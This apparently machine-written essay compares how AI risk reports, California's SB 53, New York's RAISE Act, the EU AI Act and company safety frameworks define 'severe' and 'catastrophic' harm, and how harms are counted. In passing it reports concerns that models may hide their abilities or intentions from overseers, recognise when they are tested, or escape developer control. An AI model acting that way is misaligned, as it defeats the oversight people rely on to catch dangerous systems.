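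Three of these uses cover deaths. In its executive summary, the panel links sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users whatever the facts, to "several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". Later it twice mentions "serious harm" from chatbots used for companionship or mental health advice, and both times its examples include deaths. Because the summary says "including", "severe" must also cover incidents in which nobody died, and the panel does not say how bad those were. The other "severe" describes the distress that a 14-year-old boy disclosed to a chatbot before he died by suicide.

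The panel's remaining uses of "serious" describe the consequences of factual errors in health advice, privacy risks from chatbots that collect intimate details, and incidents that companies must report under EU rules. It also calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which sets an upper limit on how serious the dilemma is.

The panel writes that current oversight cannot "adequately manage" the risk of losing control of AI agents. Its reason is that overseers have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel uses "adequate" only once, to describe the infrastructure a country needs before it can benefit from AI.

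"Catastrophic" has the least support. The panel writes that the gap between AI's growing capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is that novices may misuse AI for fraud, social engineering, cyberattacks, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation, and its second is the difficulty of keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These are causes, and their results could range from a fraud that empties one pensioner's bank account to a pandemic started by misused biotechnology. The second use of the word is in a warning against building systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". The panel gives no example of such harm and never mentions extinction, the obvious candidate.

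In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues use "severe" for what a medical error may do to one patient and, a few pages later, for the end of humanity, so readers can infer almost nothing about the size of a harm from the word. This differs from the scale that someone who read only the UN report might infer, with "severe" for harm to individuals and "catastrophic" for disasters that affect a whole society.

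### Words borrowed from other people

Some of the thresholds come from the companies' own documents. In their table of company safety frameworks, Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's "High" tier covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to "severe harm". Google's thresholds concern a heightened risk of "severe harm", and Anthropic's safety levels rise with "catastrophic" risk. Bengio and colleagues are right to keep the companies' words in a summary, but they leave out any explanation the companies give of how much harm those words require. As a result, two companies may appear to share a standard when they don't.

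Companies can use one tier label in very different ways. In the same table, a "High" rating means that OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls, Microsoft carries out further review and mitigation, and Meta does not release the model. Bengio and colleagues tell readers that companies define their tiers differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also notes that developers set their own thresholds, but it gives no similar caution about the adjectives.

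A percentage can also depend on a threshold that a report borrows from a study without stating it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave "potentially harmful" answers to 19% of medical questions. The UN panel, writing about chatbots and mental health, cites a figure of 9% for "harmful responses". Each figure depends on what the researchers counted as harmful, and neither panel repeats the criterion, so readers can't conclude that the second group of chatbots was about half as dangerous. If one team counted any advice that a doctor would correct, and the other counted only advice that could injure someone, the two figures would not be comparable.

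Borrowing a term can also be harmless. When the UN panel writes that companies will have to report "serious" incidents under EU rules, readers know that "serious" is a legal term and that they can look up its meaning in the law. But readers who see "severe harm" in a table of company policies have less reason to suspect that each company means something different by it.

### Contrasts and conditions

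A writer can also set a threshold by contrasting one harm with another. The sample contains one such comparison. Bengio and colleagues write that their section on loss of control focuses on "particularly severe scenarios", in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. But they have just defined loss of control in general this way, so the condition doesn't narrow anything down. "Severe" gets its meaning from the next sentence, where they distinguish these scenarios from today's cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. This places "particularly severe" somewhere above the failures that already happen.

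The section before it describes such failures, including ones in medicine that could cause "severe harm". The two passages are consistent, because a particularly severe harm can be worse than a severe one. But a reader who infers the meaning of "severe" from the contrast will set the threshold too high for the medical passage, and one who infers it from the medical passage will set it too low for loss of control.

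The UN panel uses a milder contrast. It says the same AI models help with paperwork in clinics and answer patients' questions about their health, and that errors in those answers have "serious consequences". "Serious" here means roughly "worse than a mistake in the paperwork". That is precise enough for the panel's point that the same system can suit one task and not another, but a regulator deciding which errors a hospital must report would need a more exact definition.

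Conditional sentences draw attention away from the threshold for "severe". A minister who reads that some risks "could be severe if they materialise" will naturally ask whether they will materialise. Someone who replies "that will never happen" disputes the likelihood but leaves the judgement in "severe" unchallenged, like the approval in Vayrynen's example of "chaste". A sceptic who thinks the harm would be modest even if it occurred then has to object to a word that everyone else has already accepted.

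Another conditional conveys very little because it lacks a threshold. Discussing policy on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that permitting broad deployment "may increase risk if safeguards prove inadequate". If "inadequate" means "too weak to stop the risk from growing", the sentence means only that risk may grow if nothing stops it, which no evidence could refute. The claim would be testable if they specified what the safeguards must achieve, such as blocking nearly all attempts by an AI system to copy itself to another computer. They do acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that it is hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified.

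### From chapter to summary

When authors shorten a chapter into a summary, they can leave out the threshold that defines a word. In the body of their section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others find it implausible because they expect either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The key points box at the start of the section also mentions extinction and the disagreement, and adds the "marginalisation" of humanity as another possible outcome.

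The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control defines the scenarios, states that current systems lack the capabilities to cause them, and adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It does not mention extinction, marginalisation or the disagreement. The only indication of how bad the outcome might be is the opening statement that some emerging risks "could be severe if they materialise", which also covers every other uncertain risk in the report. An official who read only the summary could reasonably take "severe" to mean something like a very large cyberattack.

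The definition of loss of control also changes slightly. In the chapter, it means that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". In the summary and the glossary, it means that there is "no clear path" to regaining control. Suppose engineers could stop a runaway system only by shutting down a continent's data centres for a month. That path would be clear but extremely costly, so this would count as loss of control under the chapter's definition but arguably not under the summary's.

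In the UN report, a finding about mental health sounds firmer in its shortened versions. In the full passage, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. The section's main takeaway leaves out the allegation and refers to "documented cases of serious harm including death". The executive summary also changes "serious" to "severe", describing "severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths".

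The panel's wording is partly defensible. The deaths did happen, so "documented" is accurate, and the phrase "has been linked to" in the executive summary does not mean that chatbots caused them. The courts have to decide whether the chatbots contributed, but the summary does not mention that this is in dispute. The panel also defines neither "serious" nor "severe", so readers cannot tell whether the move from the first word to the second changed the meaning or only the style.

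The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release states another finding more strongly than the panel's executive summary does. The summary states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. In the press release, Bengio says that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". This is a much larger claim, because an agent that violates an instruction may do nothing worse than delete the wrong file, although the panel does warn of catastrophic outcomes elsewhere in the summary. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, presents Bengio's claim as a warning from the panel itself.

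### The case for ordinary words

These words suit the reports' readers, who are busy, come from many countries and are mostly not specialists. Everyone understands roughly what "severe" means, whereas readers would have to keep checking the glossary if a finding were full of defined terms. Both panels also use such words sparingly. Twelve uses in nearly 40 pages is not many, and the UN panel often gives figures instead, such as the success rate of attacks on AI coding agents (up to 84%).

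For many risks there are no figures to give. Bengio and colleagues write that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks. They added forecasts and scenarios to the second edition, but these cover what AI will be able to do, not how many people will get hurt. With a precise threshold, readers might also think the authors had measured something they had only judged to be large.

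Leaving "severe" undefined could also be defended as a way to respect differences between countries, but this defence is weaker than it looks. The reports' writers observe that acceptable levels of risk may vary across regions, and they want governments to be able to act on their own communities' values. Fixing "severe" at a certain number of deaths would mean choosing for everyone. But a government can apply its own threshold only if it knows roughly how much harm the writers expect, and "could be severe" doesn't give that estimate.

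The argument from context is better, and it holds for much of the text. The section on loss of control makes clear that "catastrophic" means something far worse than a short-term financial loss. The argument fails mainly in the summaries, which busy officials are most likely to read. Half of the UN panel's uses of "severe" and "catastrophic" are in its three-page executive summary, and the safety report's executive summary gives no threshold for "severe" or "serious".

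The summary could have described the disagreement in plain language. Bengio and colleagues had already done so in the key points of their chapter, where they wrote that some experts take the possible extinction of humanity seriously and others consider such scenarios implausible. Repeating this would have added only a sentence to the summary. They may have left it out to avoid giving a disputed possibility too much prominence. That is a defensible judgement about emphasis, but a reader who sees only "severe" cannot tell that anyone made it.

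## "Severe" and "catastrophic": how large a harm must be

Assessment panels can leave "severe" and "catastrophic" undefined because nobody's legal duties depend on how they use the words. Lawmakers and AI companies have less freedom, because a developer legally required to plan for "catastrophic" risks needs to know which risks those are. Several governments and companies have therefore set a *harm threshold*, a limit stated in outcomes such as deaths or money lost. Thresholds differ enormously. In California a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, while in one well-known forecasting tournament a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity.

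### From 100 people to 50

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

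The number 50 is recent, and its origin is rather obscure. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the damage needed for a "critical harm" at $500 million, but for people it specified only "mass casualties". Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced both bills, included a number in SB 53, which in the version of 8 July 2025 was more than 100 people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July, gives one reason, which is that with such a "high threshold" the law would capture "only the most dire situations". That reason supports a high threshold, but it would support 1,000 people at least as well as 100.

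By 5 September the threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50. For a second hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen changes that had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. For example, Wiener had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list omitted the lower threshold, which broadened the bill because more events would reach it. The committee also removed its remark about the most dire situations and gave no new reason in its place.

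Between July and September, the bill's threshold also changed from covering the victims of a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to covering only those of a single incident. Suppose a model helps a gang attack four hospitals over a month, and each attack kills 30 people. Under the July wording, the 120 deaths could have counted together as one course of conduct. Under the law as signed, no single attack would meet the threshold. Wiener may have halved the threshold to make up for this change, or to win over somebody who wanted a stricter bill. Both are guesses, and neither committee analysis supports one over the other.

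New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* reports that the bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Gluck mistakenly calls California's threshold the higher of the two; it is lower, which makes California's law broader. The New York bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and in a later comparison Gluck finds the two definitions of catastrophic risk identical. Companies benefit when two states use the same number, which is a reason for New York to copy California, but the same reason would apply if California had chosen 500, so it doesn't justify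 the particular number.

### Thousands of people, or no number

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. A footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it chose "a high bar" so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. A risk of 900 deaths would therefore not by itself go through the company's most demanding process, though OpenAI doesn't claim that such a harm would be mild. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, used the stronger word "catastrophic" for similar sums of money and for the death or severe harm of "many individuals", without specifying how many.

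OpenAI sets a second threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules. This document covers risks of "severe harm", including those of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* also uses the phrase "severe harm", but the number of deaths it suggests is at least twenty times as high. OpenAI does warn that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would exceed the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s threshold but fall short of the number the *Preparedness Framework* suggests.

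The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described catastrophic risks in terms of "large-scale devastation" and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no such figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the gravest harms that advanced AI might cause, and its two examples are threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles SB 53's numbers in separate compliance documents.

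Plain meaning is a weak guide to size, though the two examples suggest something far worse than a few thousand deaths. Anthropic is more specific about one threshold, which covers AI systems that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. It explains in a footnote that it means weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The disease killed about seven million people by official counts and probably many more. Comparison with a known event gives readers a rough idea of size without the false precision of a number. But they still have to guess which of the pandemic's consequences a new event would have to match, since COVID-19 also closed schools and stopped much of the world's travel. The policy also changes often. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for new weapons in May, and version 3.4 is the ninth version in under three years.

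Other companies state their thresholds mainly in terms of what a model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, notes that Google DeepMind gives qualitative descriptions of how a system could help people carry out actions that risk "severe harm". Google DeepMind does not specify how many deaths or dollars in damage make a harm severe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* sets its thresholds by whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could produce a "catastrophic outcome". Meta's earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserved its top rating for models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. More models could receive the top rating under the new wording, even if Meta still requires the same amount of harm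 for an outcome to count as catastrophic.

xAI does use numbers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), it defines catastrophic misuse by thresholds for "expected fatalities and economic damage". If "expected" has its statistical sense, this is a different kind of limit from California's, because it mixes severity with likelihood.

Many companies avoid harm thresholds because they can't test for them before releasing a model. Testers can check what a model is able to do, but no test will show how many people a terrorist would go on to kill. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that *capability thresholds* have become the most common kind for biological risks. These are limits stated in terms of what an AI model can do, whatever harm follows. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance,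 is that a model gives meaningful help to novices trying to make known biological or chemical threats. Choosing which capabilities to test for still requires at least a rough idea of which outcomes are bad enough to matter. OpenAI states which outcomes it has in mind and derives its capability thresholds from them. When a company publishes only its capability thresholds, outsiders have to infer the outcomes behind them.

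### Europe, China and the forecasters

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a very low threshold for one term and an unclear one for another. A "serious incident" includes any in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to the death of one person. A "systemic risk" is a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not quantify "significant". In practice, regulators start with the amount of computing used in training, and by default they treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. This threshold is easy to apply because developers know how much computing they have used, but it does not measure harm.

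It is reasonable for a harm threshold to be higher when crossing it triggers a more burdensome duty. The threshold of one death is far lower than OpenAI's threshold of thousands, but it only requires companies to report a serious incident, which is a small burden compared with what regulators might learn from a small accident. California has a similarly low threshold for reporting. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, the developer must tell the state, even though the harm is far from catastrophic. OpenAI's threshold helps to decide when the company must hold a model back until it has built strong safeguards, which is much more burdensome. These different burdens explain some of the differences between definitions, but not California's choice of 50 over 100, since the duties attached to that number hardly depend on it.

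Chinese-led documents give more weight to whether the harm is reversible. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define "catastrophic and existential risks" as risks of major consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse" and might threaten humanity's long-term survival. They place fraud, deepfakes and failures of critical systems in other categories, some of which they consider currently more pressing. The first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, sets "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warnings. It sorts risks by the setting, the source of the threat and the capability behind it.

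The highest threshold comes from forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chances of various disasters. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of at least 10% of the people alive at its start. They needed a number so that everyone would forecast the same thing, and they chose a very large one because they wanted to study threats to civilisation. They also defined "extinction" numerically, as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

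### The definitions side by side

The table runs roughly from the smallest harm to the largest, and definitions without a number come last. Words in quotation marks come from the definitions.

| Source and date | Term | Harm to people | Loss of money or property |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | serious incident | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | "serious harm to property or the environment" |
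| California's SB 53, signed September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act as amended, signed December 2025 | catastrophic risk | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | "more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property" |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | critical harm | death or serious injury of at least 100 people | at least $1 billion |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | severe harm | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
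| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | large-scale devastation | "thousands of deaths" | "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | catastrophe | death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | none |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | catastrophic risk | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | no figure |
| Qiao and colleagues, November 2026 | catastrophic and existential risks | "widespread and difficult to reverse" | no figure |
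| EU AI Act, 2024 | systemic risk | "a significant impact on the Union market" | no figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, 2025 | severe harm | no figure | no figure |

The largest "catastrophe" in the table, a tenth of humanity, is a little over 800 million people, or about 16 million times the smallest, California's 50. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the tournament's organisers were writing questions about the end of civilisation and California's legislators were writing disclosure rules. But a newspaper reader who sees "catastrophic AI risk" in two articles will not usually know which group's definition each article uses.

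The definitions also reverse the usual order of the two words, since most English speakers would rank a catastrophic harm above a severe one. A harm must affect thousands of people to count as severe under OpenAI's main policy, but it can count as catastrophic in California if it affects only 51. If a panel quoted a company on "severe" harm and a legislator on "catastrophic" harm in the same paragraph, many readers would misjudge which harm was larger.

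### What the numbers imply about money and lives

Most of the numerical definitions have one threshold for people and another for money. Dividing the second by the first gives the sum that counts as much as one person, at least for the purpose of reaching the threshold:

- In SB 53, $1 billion divided by 50 people is $20 million each.
- In the RAISE Act as passed, $1 billion divided by 100 people is $10 million each.
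- For OpenAI, $200 billion divided by 2,000 people is $100 million each. The words are loose, though. If "thousands" can be anything from 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" anything from $200 billion to $900 billion, the ratio could be as low as $22 million or as high as $450 million.

Anthropic's old examples give the same range as OpenAI's definition.

For comparison, US government agencies use a figure called the *value of a statistical life* to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation put it at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The figure is based on how much money people will give up for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death.

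On this comparison, New York's original bill gave lives slightly less weight against money than the Department of Transportation does, and SB 53 gives them slightly more. OpenAI's definition gives them about seven times as much weight as the Department does, if the middle figure is right. When Wiener cut California's threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept the $1 billion threshold, the implied value of a person doubled, from below the official figure to above it.

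Little can be concluded from this. A legislator who thought the two thresholds were equivalent would have halved both, so the change to only one suggests that nobody was calculating a ratio. The thresholds are alternatives, and legislators may have chosen a round number that looked right for each. The money threshold may also have another purpose, such as keeping ordinary computer failures out of the law.

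SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values a "serious" injury at 10.5% of a life, a "severe" one at 26.6% and a "critical" one at 59.3%. Agencies rarely assign exact values to these adjectives. At the department's rate, 50 serious injuries without a death would amount to about $72 million of harm, a fourteenth of SB 53's threshold for property damage. The state may not mean the same thing by "serious injury" as the department does, but the implied value of a person clearly depends on who gets hurt and how badly.

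The value of a statistical life is a poor guide to catastrophes. It measures what people will pay to avoid small, separate risks, but a disaster that kills thousands of people at once may do further damage by overwhelming hospitals or bringing down a government. The ratios are useful mainly for showing that anyone who puts thresholds for both deaths and financial loss in one definition has taken a position, perhaps unintentionally, on how lives compare with money.

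### The missing reasons

The lack of reasons for these numbers drew criticism before SB 53 existed. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company estimated it from evidence such as test results and sorted its models into safety levels. Such an instrument should measure what it is meant to measure, and different people using it should get the same answer. Kasirzadeh found six obstacles to this, including the absence of a "clear and rigorous justification" for the numbers that define a catastrophe.

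Kasirzadeh asks why the threshold should be 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, or hundreds of billions of dollars and not hundreds of millions. Whoever sets it exercises power, because they help define the value of human life. They may also have an interest in the result. A developer could argue for a higher number of deaths so that its system fell into a lower risk level and escaped stricter rules. Countries that adopted different thresholds might also come into friction with each other. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups that include ethicists and economists as well as AI researchers. The groups would publish their reasons for the thresholds they recommend, and would consider how often to revise them and how to include harms such as social disruption.

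The worry about self-interest is reasonable, though Kasirzadeh offers it as a possibility and not as something a company has done. The complaint about missing reasons has held up better. The closest any company policy comes to a reply is OpenAI's remark about setting a high bar, published seven months later. Like the California committee's remark about dire situations, it explains why the threshold is high but not why it is at thousands of people. Anthropic no longer gives a general figure, but this doesn't answer the criticism. People at the company still have to judge which harms are catastrophic, and outsiders now have less to check their judgement against. Anthropic concedes something similar when it writes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

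Later reviews found the same gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company policies with international risk management standards and concludes that the companies often leave their reasons for choosing thresholds implicit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop two years after Kasirzadeh's paper, still describes work on intolerable risks as an "emerging area" that borrows from arms control and the laws of war.

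Defenders of the numbers can point out that no argument could single out 50, and that a threshold may only need to fall within a reasonable range. Legislators cannot prove that people become fit to vote at 18 either, but a country needs some voting age, and 18 is a sensible one. This defence works well for the choice between 50 and 100. One of Alexandrova's rules for value-laden claims is to check whether the disagreement matters, and here it mostly doesn't. SB 53 requires a company to publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and a company that prepares for engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids would write much the same plan with either number. The defence is much weaker for the choice between 50 people and several thousand, because a developer that worries only about the larger events could consistently decide to do nothing special about an attack on hospitals that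 might kill 300 patients.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also objected to SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, which covers employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee, they called such terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. The law already had one for severity, at more than 50 casualties, but it gives no figure for likelihood. Officials can count the dead and injured after a disaster, but a developer has to decide beforehand whether the risk of one that large is "foreseeable and material". Ruth and Marco, the two invented experts on hospital attacks, agree that there is a 3% chance of an attack with at least 50 deaths in the coming year. They could accept California's definition of catastrophic harm and still disagree about whether 3% is material.

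### Three invented events

Three invented cases show the effect of applying several thresholds to the same event. In the first, an AI agent acting without human supervision shuts down the hospital computers in one region, killing sixty patients and causing $40 million in property damage. In the second, a similar agent wrecks the machinery in several chip factories, causing $3 billion in property damage but no injuries. In the third, terrorists use a model's expert-level advice to make and release a virus that kills eight million people worldwide and does trillions of dollars of economic damage.

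| Definition | Hospital attack | Factory attack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident", EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Catastrophic", SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Critical harm", RAISE Act as passed | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Severe harm", OpenAI, 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| "Large-scale devastation", Anthropic, 2023 | No | No | Yes |
| "Catastrophic", Anthropic, 2026 | No | No | Probably |
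| "Catastrophe", forecasting tournament | No | No | No |

The table leaves out the definitions that are too open-ended to determine whether an event qualifies. A Google DeepMind employee could reasonably call any of the three events severe.

The hospital attack, which killed 60 people, counts as catastrophic under California law only because SB 53's threshold was lowered, without explanation, in the summer of 2025. The July version set it at more than 100 people. The law's definition also depends on the kind of event, and in this case the agent acted alone. If a criminal had directed it at every step, the same deaths might not have counted.

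The damage from the factory attack exceeds the threshold in both state laws by $2 billion, but it would have to be dozens of times greater to reach OpenAI's threshold. A company could therefore be legally required to plan for such an attack as a catastrophe even though the attack would be less than severe under the company's own policy.

The pandemic meets every numerical definition except the one used in the forecasting tournament. Its eight million deaths are about 0.1% of humanity, and the tournament's threshold is a hundred times higher. The pandemic is about as deadly as COVID-19, so it matches the one yardstick in Anthropic's current policy. It probably counts as catastrophic under that policy, but no one can be certain because the policy relies on the word's plain meaning.

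## Which harms are counted and how they are added up

Anyone who applies a harm threshold, such as 50 deaths, has to decide which harms to include in the total. Suppose doctors link a health advice chatbot to two deaths a week for a year, 104 in all, because users trusted its reassurance and went to hospital too late. Suppose also that an AI agent at a chemical plant escapes its operators' control and causes a gas leak that kills 60 people in one night. The chatbot's toll is higher, but only the gas leak could count as catastrophic under California's law.

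### Which kinds of harm count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts deaths, serious injuries, and damage to or loss of property. It does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether a psychotic breakdown would qualify. A rigged election would not count unless it also caused one of these three harms.

Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, doesn't count. If a cyberattack does $300 million of damage to a company's computers and its stock market value drops by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold of $1 billion. The law gives no reason for this. A sensible one would be to avoid counting part of the same loss twice, since a share price already reflects what the company owns. But the rule also leaves out real losses, for example to people whose pensions depend on the shares.

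Lost business is harder to classify, because lawyers could argue over whether it is a loss of property. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. If an AI agent caused a similar outage, much of the cost would be business lost to cancelled flights and closed shops.

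OpenAI counts different kinds of harm in different documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, adds "harmful manipulation", including election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and, unlike for the other categories, does not describe levels of capability for it. Deaths and financial losses are also a poor measure of the harm done by stealing an election. The *Preparedness Framework* lists a harm only if, among other conditions, testers can measure the capability behind it, so even a very bad harm can be left out because that capability is hard to measure.

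### Adding up separate events

Under the single-incident rule in SB 53 and New York's amended law, the gas leak passes the threshold. The chatbot's 104 deaths are 104 incidents with one victim each, so none of them comes close. (The leak also qualifies only because the agent escaped its operators' control. If it had misread a gauge while following instructions, the 60 deaths would probably not count either.)

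The single-incident rule is practical because it doesn't require choosing a period over which to count deaths. The chatbot causes about nine deaths a month, but its total for the year passes 50 in the 26th week. Over ten years, even a product that killed one user every two months would reach 60 deaths, and ladders would also count as catastrophic. The number of users matters too. A total of 104 deaths a year is about one in a million among 100 million users, but about one in a hundred among 10,000, a rate at which any reasonable regulator would take the product off sale.

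Another approach uses *expected harm*, which multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this as the basis for thresholds on misuse, where a person uses AI to hurt others. This approach reverses the single-incident rule's result for the two invented cases. If a leak like this one has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the expected harm is six deaths a year from the leak and 104 from the chatbot.

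### Harm that happens regularly

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental work. They define a severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold open but exclude any harm that happens regularly. For example, they do not count a self-driving car crash as severe, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

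The rule follows from how they propose to deal with risks. For most risks, a company can "observe and mitigate" by releasing a technology in stages, watching for accidents and fixing their causes. Waiting for an accident would be too late for a severe harm, so researchers have to rule it out in advance, as physicists on the Manhattan Project did when they worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. By this test, the deaths the chatbot causes are not severe, because investigators can study the first few and the company can change the product.

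This is a useful way to sort risks by the precautions they need, but a misleading way to use the word "severe". Deaths that happen a few at a time can still add up to a large harm. Road crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Under this rule, gas leaks that each killed 60 people could also no longer count as severe if they began to happen every month, even though they would kill more people. And a chance to observe a harm does not by itself prevent more of it, since the chatbot's users were still dying in week 52.

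Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide which harms between car crashes and the end of humanity are severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that society has reached no consensus, so DeepMind has to state what scale of harm it means. To examine one of DeepMind's safety arguments, the reviewers had to write their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Neither the chatbot nor the gas leak would meet this definition.

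### Permanent harm and unequal harm

Some definitions give extra weight to irreversible harm. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a capability is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so a slow harm that could still be remedied does not qualify. SB 53 gives permanence no weight, so destroying machinery that a factory can replace within months counts the same as destroying an archive with no copies if the dollar damage is equal.

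Whether a harm is irreversible depends on whose loss is considered. The harm to each of the chatbot's 104 victims is irreversible, but their country will recover, and the company could withdraw the product tomorrow. Human extinction is irreversible in a further sense, since nobody would be left to recover. Every fatal accident is irreversible for the people it kills, so a finding that a risk is "irreversible" should specify whether that applies to individuals, a country or humanity.

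Totals also don't show who is harmed. A single theft that took $1.1 billion from one bank would exceed SB 53's financial threshold, and so would one that took $1,100 from each of a million pensioners, but the second would leave far more people unable to pay their rent.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If 950 of 1,000 people who use a chatbot for company each gain one point on a well-being scale and the other 50 each lose ten, the average user gains 0.45 points. A study that reported only this average would make the product look beneficial. Similarly, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others and little or no difference for the rest. They also warn that subgroup comparisons are unreliable unless the analysis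 is well designed.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety should focus on present harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. (AUC is a common measure of how accurately a system classifies things.) It borrows from Ralph Nader, who attacked the American car industry in the 1960s for treating safety as a matter of better drivers and roads, never better cars. The comparison is apt because whoever defines "safety" can leave out the part they would have to fix. But it doesn't settle how much extra weight unequal harm should get. For example, someone who thinks 60 deaths in one poor district are worse than 60 spread across a country still has to decide how much worse.

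### Harm that would have happened anyway

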